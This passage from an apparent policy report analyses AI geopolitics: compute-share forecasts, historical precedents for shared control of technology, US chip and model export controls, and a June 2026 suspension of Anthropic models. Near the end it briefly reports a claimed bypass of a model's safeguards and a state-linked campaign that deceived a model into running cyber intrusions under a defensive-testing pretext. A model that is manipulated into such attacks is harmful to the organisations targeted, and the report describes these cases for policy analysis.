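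*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* is more confident than either. It assumes that a single factor will be decisive, and claims that this makes futures with fast AI progress easier to predict than most. The same assumption leaves little room for the supply-chain leverage that Carnegie recommends.

### Europe's share of compute in 2031

Europe 2031 is a scenario about how Europe might fall behind in AI, with an epilogue in which it changes course. Unlike Carnegie's four worlds, it comes with a numerical forecast. Its *Compute Forecast* projects that the capacity of the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 in 2031. In the forecast, growth slows from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because there are too few of the most advanced lithography machines.

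The forecast checks this total against the number of chipmaking machines. About 700 should exist by 2031, enough in theory to make chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 onwards. If half of that capacity went to AI chips, the limit would be 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly above the forecast total. This also supports the Dutch strategy in Chokepoint World, since ASML would supply the machines for the step that limited everyone's production.

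| Share of world AI compute, in gigawatts | Recent | 2031, default | 2031, epilogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | not given | just under 70% | about 60% |
| China | about 11% | about 15% | about 13.5% |
| Europe | about 5% | just over 5% | 15% |
| Rest of the world | not given | about 11% | slightly less |

In the default case, Europe's capacity grows from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 21 in 2031, with France holding 37 percent of it. Other regions grow nearly as fast or faster, so Europe gains almost no share. Its share rises to 8 percent in 2028 and then falls back. The forecast assumes that companies complete most of the projects they have planned or announced, and that European policy becomes no more ambitious.

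In the epilogue, Europe's share triples, which would take about 56 gigawatts. Most of the extra sites would open in 2030 or 2031, even if governments decided to build them in 2026. The world total would stay the same because chip factories are already working close to their limit, so nearly all of Europe's gain would come from the American share.

The measure of effective poles used earlier for chip shares gives 2.0 for the default and 2.5 for the epilogue, counting Europe as one state. The 2.5 overstates how multipolar the epilogue's world would be, because part of the plan is to attract American AI companies to European sites, and Europe 2031 counts data centres in Europe as European whoever owns them. Its Chinese figure comes from a database of chip owners, so the table mixes two methods. Europe 2031 says that owning compute would make foreigners hesitate to cut Europe off. An American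 company's data centre in Portugal gives Europe some leverage, since the local government controls the site and its electricity, but the company still decides which models run there.

Measuring capacity in gigawatts also overstates China's share, because its chips do less work for the same power. Europe 2031 acknowledges that China's present share is 11.5 percent in gigawatts but about 5 percent in H100-equivalents. The European figures are rough too. If world capacity more than doubles during 2026, Europe's 2 gigawatts at the end of the year would be only about 3 percent of the total, and its share would have to fall before rising to 8 percent. Europe 2031 also acknowledges that its list of data centres may include some that nobody will build and omit others that companies have not announced.

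### Whom the public trusts

Opinion surveys give some evidence of whether people would accept the resulting order, which compute forecasts and games do not. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The median share across the countries who said they did was about half for the EU, a little over a third for the United States and roughly a quarter for China.

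The public's preferred regulator, the EU, has about a twentieth of the world's AI compute. This preference supports a multipolar order in the sense that several governments would have a say in the rules, and it suggests that a purely American or Chinese rulebook would meet resistance in many countries. It is not evidence that people want Europe to build frontier models, since someone can trust Brussels to write the rules and still prefer an American chatbot.

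The EU may also lead partly because many of the surveyed countries are EU members and China is not among them. Pew asked about regulation, not how people feel about depending on foreign AI. A survey on dependence would need to mention the trade-offs, for instance by asking whether people would accept a weaker model or higher taxes so that no foreign government could switch off the AI in their hospitals.

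## Historical precedents for shared control, and the AI proposals built on them

Governments have shared control of powerful technologies before, and many proposals for sharing AI copy one of those arrangements. Four precedents come up often: the post-war attempt to put atomic energy under the United Nations, the satellite consortium Intelsat, the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. Unlike games and surveys, they show what states have actually agreed to pool and on what terms. But people who propose an AI version usually pick the precedent themselves, so the differences deserve as much attention as the similarities.

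### The Baruch Plan and the non-proliferation treaty

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed handing the dangerous parts of atomic technology to a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this the most detailed American proposal of the period. The Authority would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and bomb-related plants. It would supply countries with fuel for power stations, in a form that the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use for weapons. It would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed.

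The consultants wanted international ownership because they did not think inspections would be enough. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN, explained that if only the Authority may do dangerous work, anyone else seen doing it is breaking the rules, and inspectors do not have to guess what a national plant is for (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

Baruch made the plan tougher on the Soviet Union. Violators would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system was working. A survey of uranium supplies would come first, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its supplies while the United States still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to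 play, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and that the plan required it to show both before the Americans decided whether to continue the game.

The Soviet counterproposal put disarmament first. Every country would destroy its bombs within three months, national courts would punish violations, and the veto would remain. When the American plan came to a vote in December 1946, ten countries supported it. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it.

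The veto drew most of the attention. According to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*, a 1946 report, delegates privately called Baruch's clause "unrealistic". Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. Inspections were a deeper problem, because any thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet secrets and made the Soviet Union feel open to attack. Stalin had also committed himself to building a bomb, and many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Given these obstacles, Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan.

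Governments then settled for more limited controls. The UN dissolved its atomic commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, as Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) recounts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970 and created two tiers of members. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to work towards disarmament. The others promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The conferences that review the treaty adopt their conclusions by consensus, so a single member can block them.

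This unequal bargain has lasted. The treaty has 191 members, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is not the only reason so few countries have these weapons, since some also gave up the idea of a bomb in exchange for American protection. The treaty has done much less to disarm the states that already had weapons. The nine countries held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 percent of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

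The treaty is also under strain. Its 2026 review conference failed, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, most recently Iran. Six months later, according to Khotcholava (2026) in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, members still disagreed about disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, which are the three parts of the original bargain.

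### A treaty led by middle powers

The group that described the Vassal's Wager has proposed a way for middle powers to avoid it. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), they set out a binding agreement that would press the United States and China to forgo superintelligence without requiring either to join at the start. It would work in steps:

1. The agreement takes effect once its members represent at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population.
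2. Members accept checks on their own AI research. They stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them.
3. If a non-member crosses a defined red line in AI research, all members impose the same penalty together. Penalties rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, members treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and may claim a right of self-defence.

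The group hopes that membership would become more attractive as the coalition grew. If one superpower joined, the other would face isolation from most of the world and have a strong reason to follow.

The checks in step 2 could come from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt to dangerous AI development, led by the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members could launch narrow cyber or military operations against a facility developing superintelligence if other methods failed. Both plans therefore ultimately rely on deterrence by sabotage, but under a treaty everyone would at least know in advance what would provoke sabotage.

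The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together easily meet the entry condition of 20 percent of world output, but not the condition of 20 percent of world population. They have fewer than 800 million people and would need more than 1.6 billion, so India or several other populous countries would have to join. *Capability club*, a 2026 article from the European Council on Foreign Relations, cites India's light-touch approach to AI and Japan's innovation-focused law as evidence that most middle powers currently have little interest in joint regulation.

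The main objection is that the coalition would lack leverage. Washington could offer members better terms or threaten them, one at a time, until the coalition broke up. Members could agree on heavy penalties for leaving, but that would make governments more reluctant to join. A superpower cut off from chipmaking supplies could probably also build its own supply chain within a few years.

The coalition would still have some power if it included the makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, because losing new supplies would hurt a superpower within a year or two. But the Netherlands already denies China its most advanced lithography machines, so a new embargo would mostly hurt the United States, and Washington might see it as taking China's side.

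Timing makes the problem worse, because the penalties would work best early on, when few governments would think the danger serious enough to justify them. The proposal concedes that even complete economic isolation might not stop a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach.

The nuclear comparison also fails here because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the NPT, which let them keep their own weapons while limiting everyone else's. The AI proposal would instead have the weaker states enforce a ban on the strongest. A closer precedent is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries adopted in 2017 and which has been in force since 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined. That treaty has no trade penalties, so it is not a full test of the AI proposal, but it shows that most countries can ban a weapon without affecting those that have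 it.

AI is also harder to control than nuclear technology. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies develop most of it, that it is already used throughout the economy, and that its accident risks are harder to understand than those of a bomb. The public had seen Hiroshima by the time Baruch spoke, but there has been no comparable AI disaster. Rendall and colleagues expect plans for an international AI monopoly to face some of the same obstacles as atomic control. As a more modest first step, they suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety.

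### Intelsat and an international AGI project

In 1964, the United States founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to build the first global satellite network, which it could have built alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that Washington wanted to achieve a quick success in the space race, gain influence in developing countries, and prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a private network that served only rich countries.

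Members paid for the satellites and received a return on their investment. They also got free access to the technical information and could own their ground stations. Votes depended on how much each country used the system. The United States had 60.1 percent at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. After 60 days without agreement, the additional share required for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, fell to 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

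Intelsat's founders agreed on its terms within two years, partly because they were few and postponed the hardest questions. It achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later weakened Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

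Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by MacAskill, applies this model to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban large training runs outside the project. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and every founding government would have access to a kill switch that could disable them. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, and using them would require two-thirds of the founders to consent.

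The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Countries that did not join but agreed not to train frontier models would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

MacAskill's case for a multinational project over a purely national one is mainly political. Allies would demand checks on American power because they would fear being dominated, and those checks would also make it harder for an American leader to use AGI to become a dictator. Pooling money, chips and researchers might give the project a larger lead over rivals, which would let it slow down at dangerous moments. Other countries would be more likely to see the result as legitimate and to share in the benefits. But a multinational project might be slow and badly run, and secrets would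 be harder to protect with more governments involved. MacAskill tentatively favours it over both a national project and regulated private development.

The allies' protection depends heavily on the voting rules. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. All countries in good standing would split another 10 percent, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent to other countries and to companies. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes.

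That safeguard is weaker than it appears, because companies could buy shares but not votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 percent, enough for a two-thirds majority by itself. The allies would then depend on the proposal's further condition that two-thirds of the founders agree to major decisions, which would let any four of the nine block one. But the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits this condition. To give the allies a reliable way to block major decisions, the treaty would need to restore the condition or require two-thirds of all shares, including those without votes.

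The kill switches are the stronger protection, but Washington would probably not let eight foreign governments shut down data centres on its territory. It needs the switches less than a suspicious ally does. MacAskill thinks American leaders would be more willing to make such concessions if they expected AI progress to accelerate sharply, but he thinks they probably won't expect this. In that case, the main attractions would be sharing costs and securing the supply of chips.

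Several differences from Intelsat make agreement harder. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so Washington gladly gave up later influence in return for control at the start. That trade is much less attractive if Washington expects its lead in AI to grow. Intelsat also began before there was a commercial satellite industry to displace, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic together already earn more than $100 billion a year. Intelsat's Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started late and stayed small, but Chinese AI developers are only months behind American ones. An AI monopoly would therefore need China's consent, or would have to hold back a much stronger rival than any Intelsat faced.

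The United States did not need foreign technology to build Intelsat's satellites, but it needs TSMC and ASML to make AI chips. Allies could therefore bargain for better terms than Intelsat's members got, though this might prolong negotiations.

A member that broke the rules would also do far more damage. Baruch estimated in 1946 that a state seizing one of the Authority's atomic plants might need a year to build a bomb. A government that seized a data centre and could decrypt a finished AI model could use it immediately. Theft is a similar danger. A reader of the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objects that a multinational project might be unable to stop its technology from spreading. That would matter little for a satellite network, but it could destroy the lead that is supposed to give an AGI project time to work on safety.

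### CERN and a "CERN for AI"

Twelve European governments founded CERN in 1954 because none of them alone could afford to match American physics laboratories. They share its particle accelerators near Geneva and pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results.

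Pooling resources suited particle physics because a large accelerator costs too much for most countries to duplicate and stays useful for decades. CERN's Large Hadron Collider, for example, has been running since 2008. The results also have little direct military or commercial value, so members lose little by publishing them. The World Wide Web, also developed at CERN, proved very valuable, but CERN put the technology in the public domain in 1993, and American companies made much of the money. This wasn't a failure for CERN, because its members had paid for research rather than an industry of their own, but it would be for a project meant to reduce dependence on American technology.

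Proposals for a "CERN for AI" differ in who would belong. In the European version, governments would share large data centres and support joint research. ECFR's article suggests that the EU open its planned AI gigafactories to other middle powers, such as Canada and Britain, in return for money and access to their computing facilities. It also proposes that participating countries link national research programmes like the Frontier AI Initiative, which France and Germany announced in November 2025 with the support of 30 leading researchers. The programmes would look for cheaper ways to reach the frontier, or focus on fields such as robotics where the leaders are less far ahead.

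The global version would be open to many more countries, perhaps through the United Nations. Natorski mentions proposals for a UN AI research organisation, as well as for bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the UN's climate panel. Including the United States and China would bring most of the world's compute and many of its best researchers into the project. But the two countries would have to share advances that each regards as a military advantage over the other.

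Openness is the hardest part of CERN to copy. If a laboratory published the weights of a model able to carry out serious cyberattacks, anyone could use it, including criminals. If the laboratory kept the weights secret, its member countries would have to decide who could use the model and for what, and one vote per country might not satisfy the governments that paid most. Forethought's study of Intelsat adds that AGI would be mainly a commercial technology, so a scientific laboratory is an odd precedent for developing it.

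CERN is a better model for research on AI safety and testing, where publishing most of the results would do little harm. A joint laboratory for this work would need far less money than a frontier developer, though it would still depend on the leading companies for access to their models.

### Airbus and a shared frontier developer

In the 1960s American companies dominated the market for large passenger aircraft. French and German manufacturers founded Airbus in 1970 to compete with them, and Spanish and British companies joined later. The partners divided the work, with Britain making wings, Germany making much of the fuselage and France assembling the aircraft in Toulouse. From 1979 the French and German partners each held 37.9 percent of the shares, the British 20 percent and the Spanish 4.2 percent, so neither of the two largest could outvote the rest. The partners' governments lent money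 to develop new models, and the companies repaid the loans out of sales.

Airbus first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after its founding. It could survive that long because airlines wanted a second supplier and a successful aircraft design sells for decades. Its first aircraft used American engines, so Airbus could compete with Boeing without first replacing every American supplier.

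An AI version would be a company or agency that built frontier models for several middle powers. Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and EU countries might each contribute money, researchers or data centres in return for guaranteed access. The case for pooling is plain from ECFR's count of leading models released in 2024, with 73 from the United States and China and 13 from all other countries combined. Nobody has published a detailed budget for such a developer, but one can estimate its cost from the figures for European data centres.

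Each of the EU's planned gigafactories would cost about 4.3 billion euros and could hold up to 100,000 advanced chips. If each chip performed like an Nvidia H100 and ran at 40 percent of its peak speed, one gigafactory could repeat the training run for xAI's Grok 3, a leading model of early 2025, in about 100 days.

Staying there is harder. The largest training runs have grown about 4.5-fold a year, or 20-fold over two years. A run on that scale in early 2027 would need 20 such sites to finish in 100 days, at a cost of about 85 billion euros. The real cost could be well below this because newer chips do more work for the money, but the estimate also leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of serving users.

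The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia could afford 85 billion euros, about 0.3 percent of their combined annual output. That sum is about a seventh of what five American companies expect to invest in 2026, and the gap may soon become unmanageable if spending keeps growing. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if the trend continues, or around 3 percent of the same countries' annual output.

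A developer that pools several countries' resources could spend much less by following the leaders than by trying to match them. DeepSeek's R1 took so little compute that one European site could repeat its training run in little more than a day. But a follower's model is worth paying for only if countries need something better than a free model and can manage with one a year behind the frontier. The case for building one would also be stronger if developers stopped publishing good open models.

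Airbus is a poor guide to how quickly a joint AI venture could catch up. Airbus took decades to do so in an industry where products changed slowly, but an AI model can lose its customers within months. It also had established aircraft companies to build on, while Mistral and Cohere are well behind the AI frontier. Washington could refuse to supply the venture with chips, though it would risk losing the Dutch chipmaking machines that its own suppliers need.

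Forethought advises middle powers to bargain for access to American models and for kill switches on American data centres rather than build their own frontier AI, because catching up looks too hard. MacAskill's proposal does include an "Airbus for AGI", but mainly as a threat that allies could use to win a place in an international project. The history of Intelsat suggests the limits of that threat. In the 1960s, European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, realised that they lacked the technology, and took the best deal they could get. A modest shared developer might therefore be useful even if it never reached the frontier, because it would make the threat more believable.

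### What four chosen cases can show

The precedents show that a leading state can share a valuable technology while keeping most of the votes, as the United States did with Intelsat, and that medium-sized countries can build a successful competitor to an American industry. Three of the four resulting organisations or treaties still exist in some form as shared undertakings, and Intelsat lasted 37 years before privatisation. But four cases are too few to tell how often such attempts succeed, and people remember successful projects more easily than failed ones.

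Unidata, a largely forgotten European computer venture, is a closer precedent for AI than Airbus. Siemens, Philips and the French company CII formed it in 1973, combining their computer businesses to compete with IBM. It collapsed two years later, when the French government decided to merge CII with a partly American-owned company instead. European countries also tried to build a shared rocket, Europa, with stages from Britain, France and Germany, but it never put a satellite into orbit. Someone who started from these two cases instead of Airbus would expect a shared AI developer to fail.

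Supporters of almost any plan can find a precedent that suits it. Natorski cites a survey by Maas and Villalobos of 47 proposals for international AI institutions, many of them modelled on existing bodies. It would be fairer to list every international technology project of a certain size before looking at how each turned out, then see which features the successful ones shared. None of the AI proposals described here does this.

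Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed, so its failure is weak evidence about the next attempt's chances. They recommend instead studying how the people involved formed their beliefs and reacted to each other. American officials, for example, badly underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and this made them less willing to compromise. A government confident of a long lead in AI could make the same mistake.

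## State conduct: restricting access to chips and models

The United States has been deciding who may have advanced AI without an international agreement. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of AI chips, and for eighteen days in June 2026 it restricted the use of two AI models. Both times it relied on export-control law, which it had used during the Cold War to keep advanced machinery from the Soviet bloc. These decisions are stronger evidence of how a leading state uses its position than games or surveys are, although there are few of them and their motives are disputed.

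### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for exports that could harm national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists controlled items by technical description and specifies the destinations for which exporters need a licence. BIS can approve an application, approve it with conditions, or refuse it.

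American export controls can apply to goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad may need an American licence if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. The United States used this rule in 2020 to stop TSMC, whose factories contain American machines, from making chips for Huawei.

Export controls can also apply to people inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as an export to that person's home country, unless the person is a permanent resident (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). BIS usually has to publish a new regulation and invite comments, but it can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by sending it an "is-informed" letter.

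It is less clear whether using a model over the internet is an export. When a customer in Paris sends a question to a model in Virginia, the model's weights stay in Virginia. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control law, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked the power to regulate it.

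### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account, attributes the controls to fear in Washington that China might misuse AI or reach AGI first. The rule applied to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the computing power of its best chips but exchanged data with other chips more slowly.

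In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by dropping the test of connection speed and relying mainly on a chip's total processing performance. This is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The main threshold was 4,800. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400. The formula ignored memory speed, so the H20 could still run trained models well.

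In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to replace these chip-by-chip restrictions with a worldwide system. Its "diffusion rule" put countries in three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy chips fairly freely, and countries under an arms embargo could buy almost none. Most others had quotas, which Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) calls unprecedented.

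The rule would also have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Open-weight models were exempt. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes how the rule also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. A developer could therefore have needed the US government's permission to export a model it had trained in Malaysia.

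The middle tier included Poland and Portugal, both NATO members. Woodward and Rogoyski report strong criticism from allies in that tier. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it with a comparable system. This spared allies the quotas but left them without a published statement of their status under US export policy.

Washington then changed its policy on chip sales to China twice. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which halted sales. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent, though he excluded the newer Blackwell and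 Rubin chips. The H200 has about the same processing performance as an H100 and almost seven times that of the H20, which Washington had blocked eight months earlier.

By late 2026 Washington had licensed large chip sales to Chinese companies, including sales of the H200, but had made it harder for them to rent chips abroad. The H200 licenses suggest that slowing China's AI was not its only aim, and the rental restrictions suggest that it was not interested only in revenue.

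Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips were never a permanent chokepoint, because developers adapt their algorithms and the grey market grows faster than enforcement. It suggests several layers of control, including one on access to running models. Washington imposed such a control two months later, but not in the deliberate way Chatham House had in mind.

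### China's rare-earth controls

China has shown that it can use export controls against the United States too. In April 2025, after steep American tariff increases, it began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Shortages appeared within weeks. Ford stopped work at a Chicago factory, and some European car-parts makers closed production lines. By July the United States had lifted its recent restrictions on selling chip-design software to China, and China had agreed to release more rare earths.

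The dispute resumed in late September, when BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any subsidiary in which they held at least half the shares. On 9 October China announced what was in effect its own foreign direct product rule, requiring licences for foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. It also planned to review exports for advanced chipmaking and for AI with military uses case by case. Three weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and each government agreed to suspend its new measure for a year.

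American officials had long said that export controls were a security matter and not open to bargaining. The 2025 agreements show that they would trade at least some of those controls to avoid a shortage of magnets. This supports Carnegie's advice that countries should hold a position in the supply chain, but it is weak evidence that the advice would work for smaller countries. China was large enough to absorb American retaliation, and it controlled most of the world's rare earth refining. The dispute also hurt European manufacturers, whose governments had little say in it.

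### The June 2026 episode day by day

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of partners a preview of Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair the flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic later extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Winter-Levy and his co-authors recount that Washington cut off those countries' access less than two weeks after the extension was announced.

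On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give federal agencies up to 30 days to examine a model before release, according to Compliance Week, a trade publication.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that a well-known figure claimed on X the next day to have defeated Fable's safety controls. That same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

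On Friday 12 June, officials reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily and gave it ninety minutes. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model, and this included Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models kept running. Amazon's cloud division said that Anthropic had asked it to remove access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

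On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic restored access to the model for a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but not yet for its international partners.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day, but only for about 20 government-approved partners, according to The Next Web (2026). Winter-Levy and his co-authors write that Washington "barred" a public release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a government request that the company accepted as a short-term step, while objecting to such a process as a lasting default. Both descriptions could be fair, since OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its best products and might not have regarded the request as optional.

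The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. The US government later dropped its limits on GPT-5.6 too.

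### The security concern and Anthropic's objection

The Commerce Department did not publish its letter, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case, which Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyber weapon. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused.

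In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. The company added that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to such bypasses, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

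Anthropic then tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the single piece of attack code in the report. If so, cutting foreigners off from Fable denied them very little on these tasks. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they cover only what Amazon's researchers tried, not everything the bypass might have made possible.

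Other evidence also suggests the government overestimated the danger. According to Christakis in *The Anthropic episode*, the New York Times reported that some of the officials involved came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading. Officials also reportedly feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that this account rests on a single source.

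Some observers suspected that the June order was politically motivated. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had blacklisted it as a supplier. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly welcomed the order. But two weeks later officials also restricted OpenAI's model, which a general worry about hacking explains better than a feud with one company.

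### Was it aimed at allies?

Several French politicians treated the order as an attack on Europe. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called it proof that Washington had a "kill switch", and party leaders from the far right to the far left demanded more technological independence. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, also spoke of sovereignty but added that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

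Christakis, a French law professor, shared some of the anger but rejects this reading. The government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans, and then looked for a law that would compel it to do so. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to ordering production than to stopping it, and no agency can recall AI software as regulators can recall a drug. Export controls were available immediately, but they apply only to foreigners. On his account, the order singled out foreigners because of the statute's limits, and American users lost Fable 5 at the same moment as French users.

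This explanation fits the public record better than coercion does. A government using access to pressure its allies would have asked them for something and restored access to those that complied. There is no sign that Washington asked any allied government for a concession, and only Anthropic is known to have made promises in exchange for access.

The motive matters less to a country that relies on American models. Washington gave its allies no exemption and no known warning, although some of their institutions had gained access to Mythos only days before. When it began to restore access to Mythos 5, it started with American organisations. Christakis cites a former American official who found it absurd that Canadians in the United States could not use a leading model while China could buy advanced American chips. The episode shows that an ally can lose access even when nobody intends to harm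 it.

The effects are harder to judge. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may reject American AI and turn elsewhere, probably to China. Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter did not rise that summer, but the platform's developers are price-conscious, so their choices are a poor guide to what governments will do. Ministries also take longer than three months to change suppliers.

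Woodward and Rogoyski compare these restrictions to earlier US control of GPS. The United States degraded the civilian signal until 2000, and even after that it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. However, a satellite network lasts for many years, while a national AI model can fall behind in months, so the same distrust may not lead to the same response.

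### Access to frontier models as a matter of defence

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence. Their main evidence about attackers is a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told one of Anthropic's models that it was doing defensive testing, then had it carry out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, a few of which it broke into. In British government tests, an attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps in these tests as one from eighteen months earlier.

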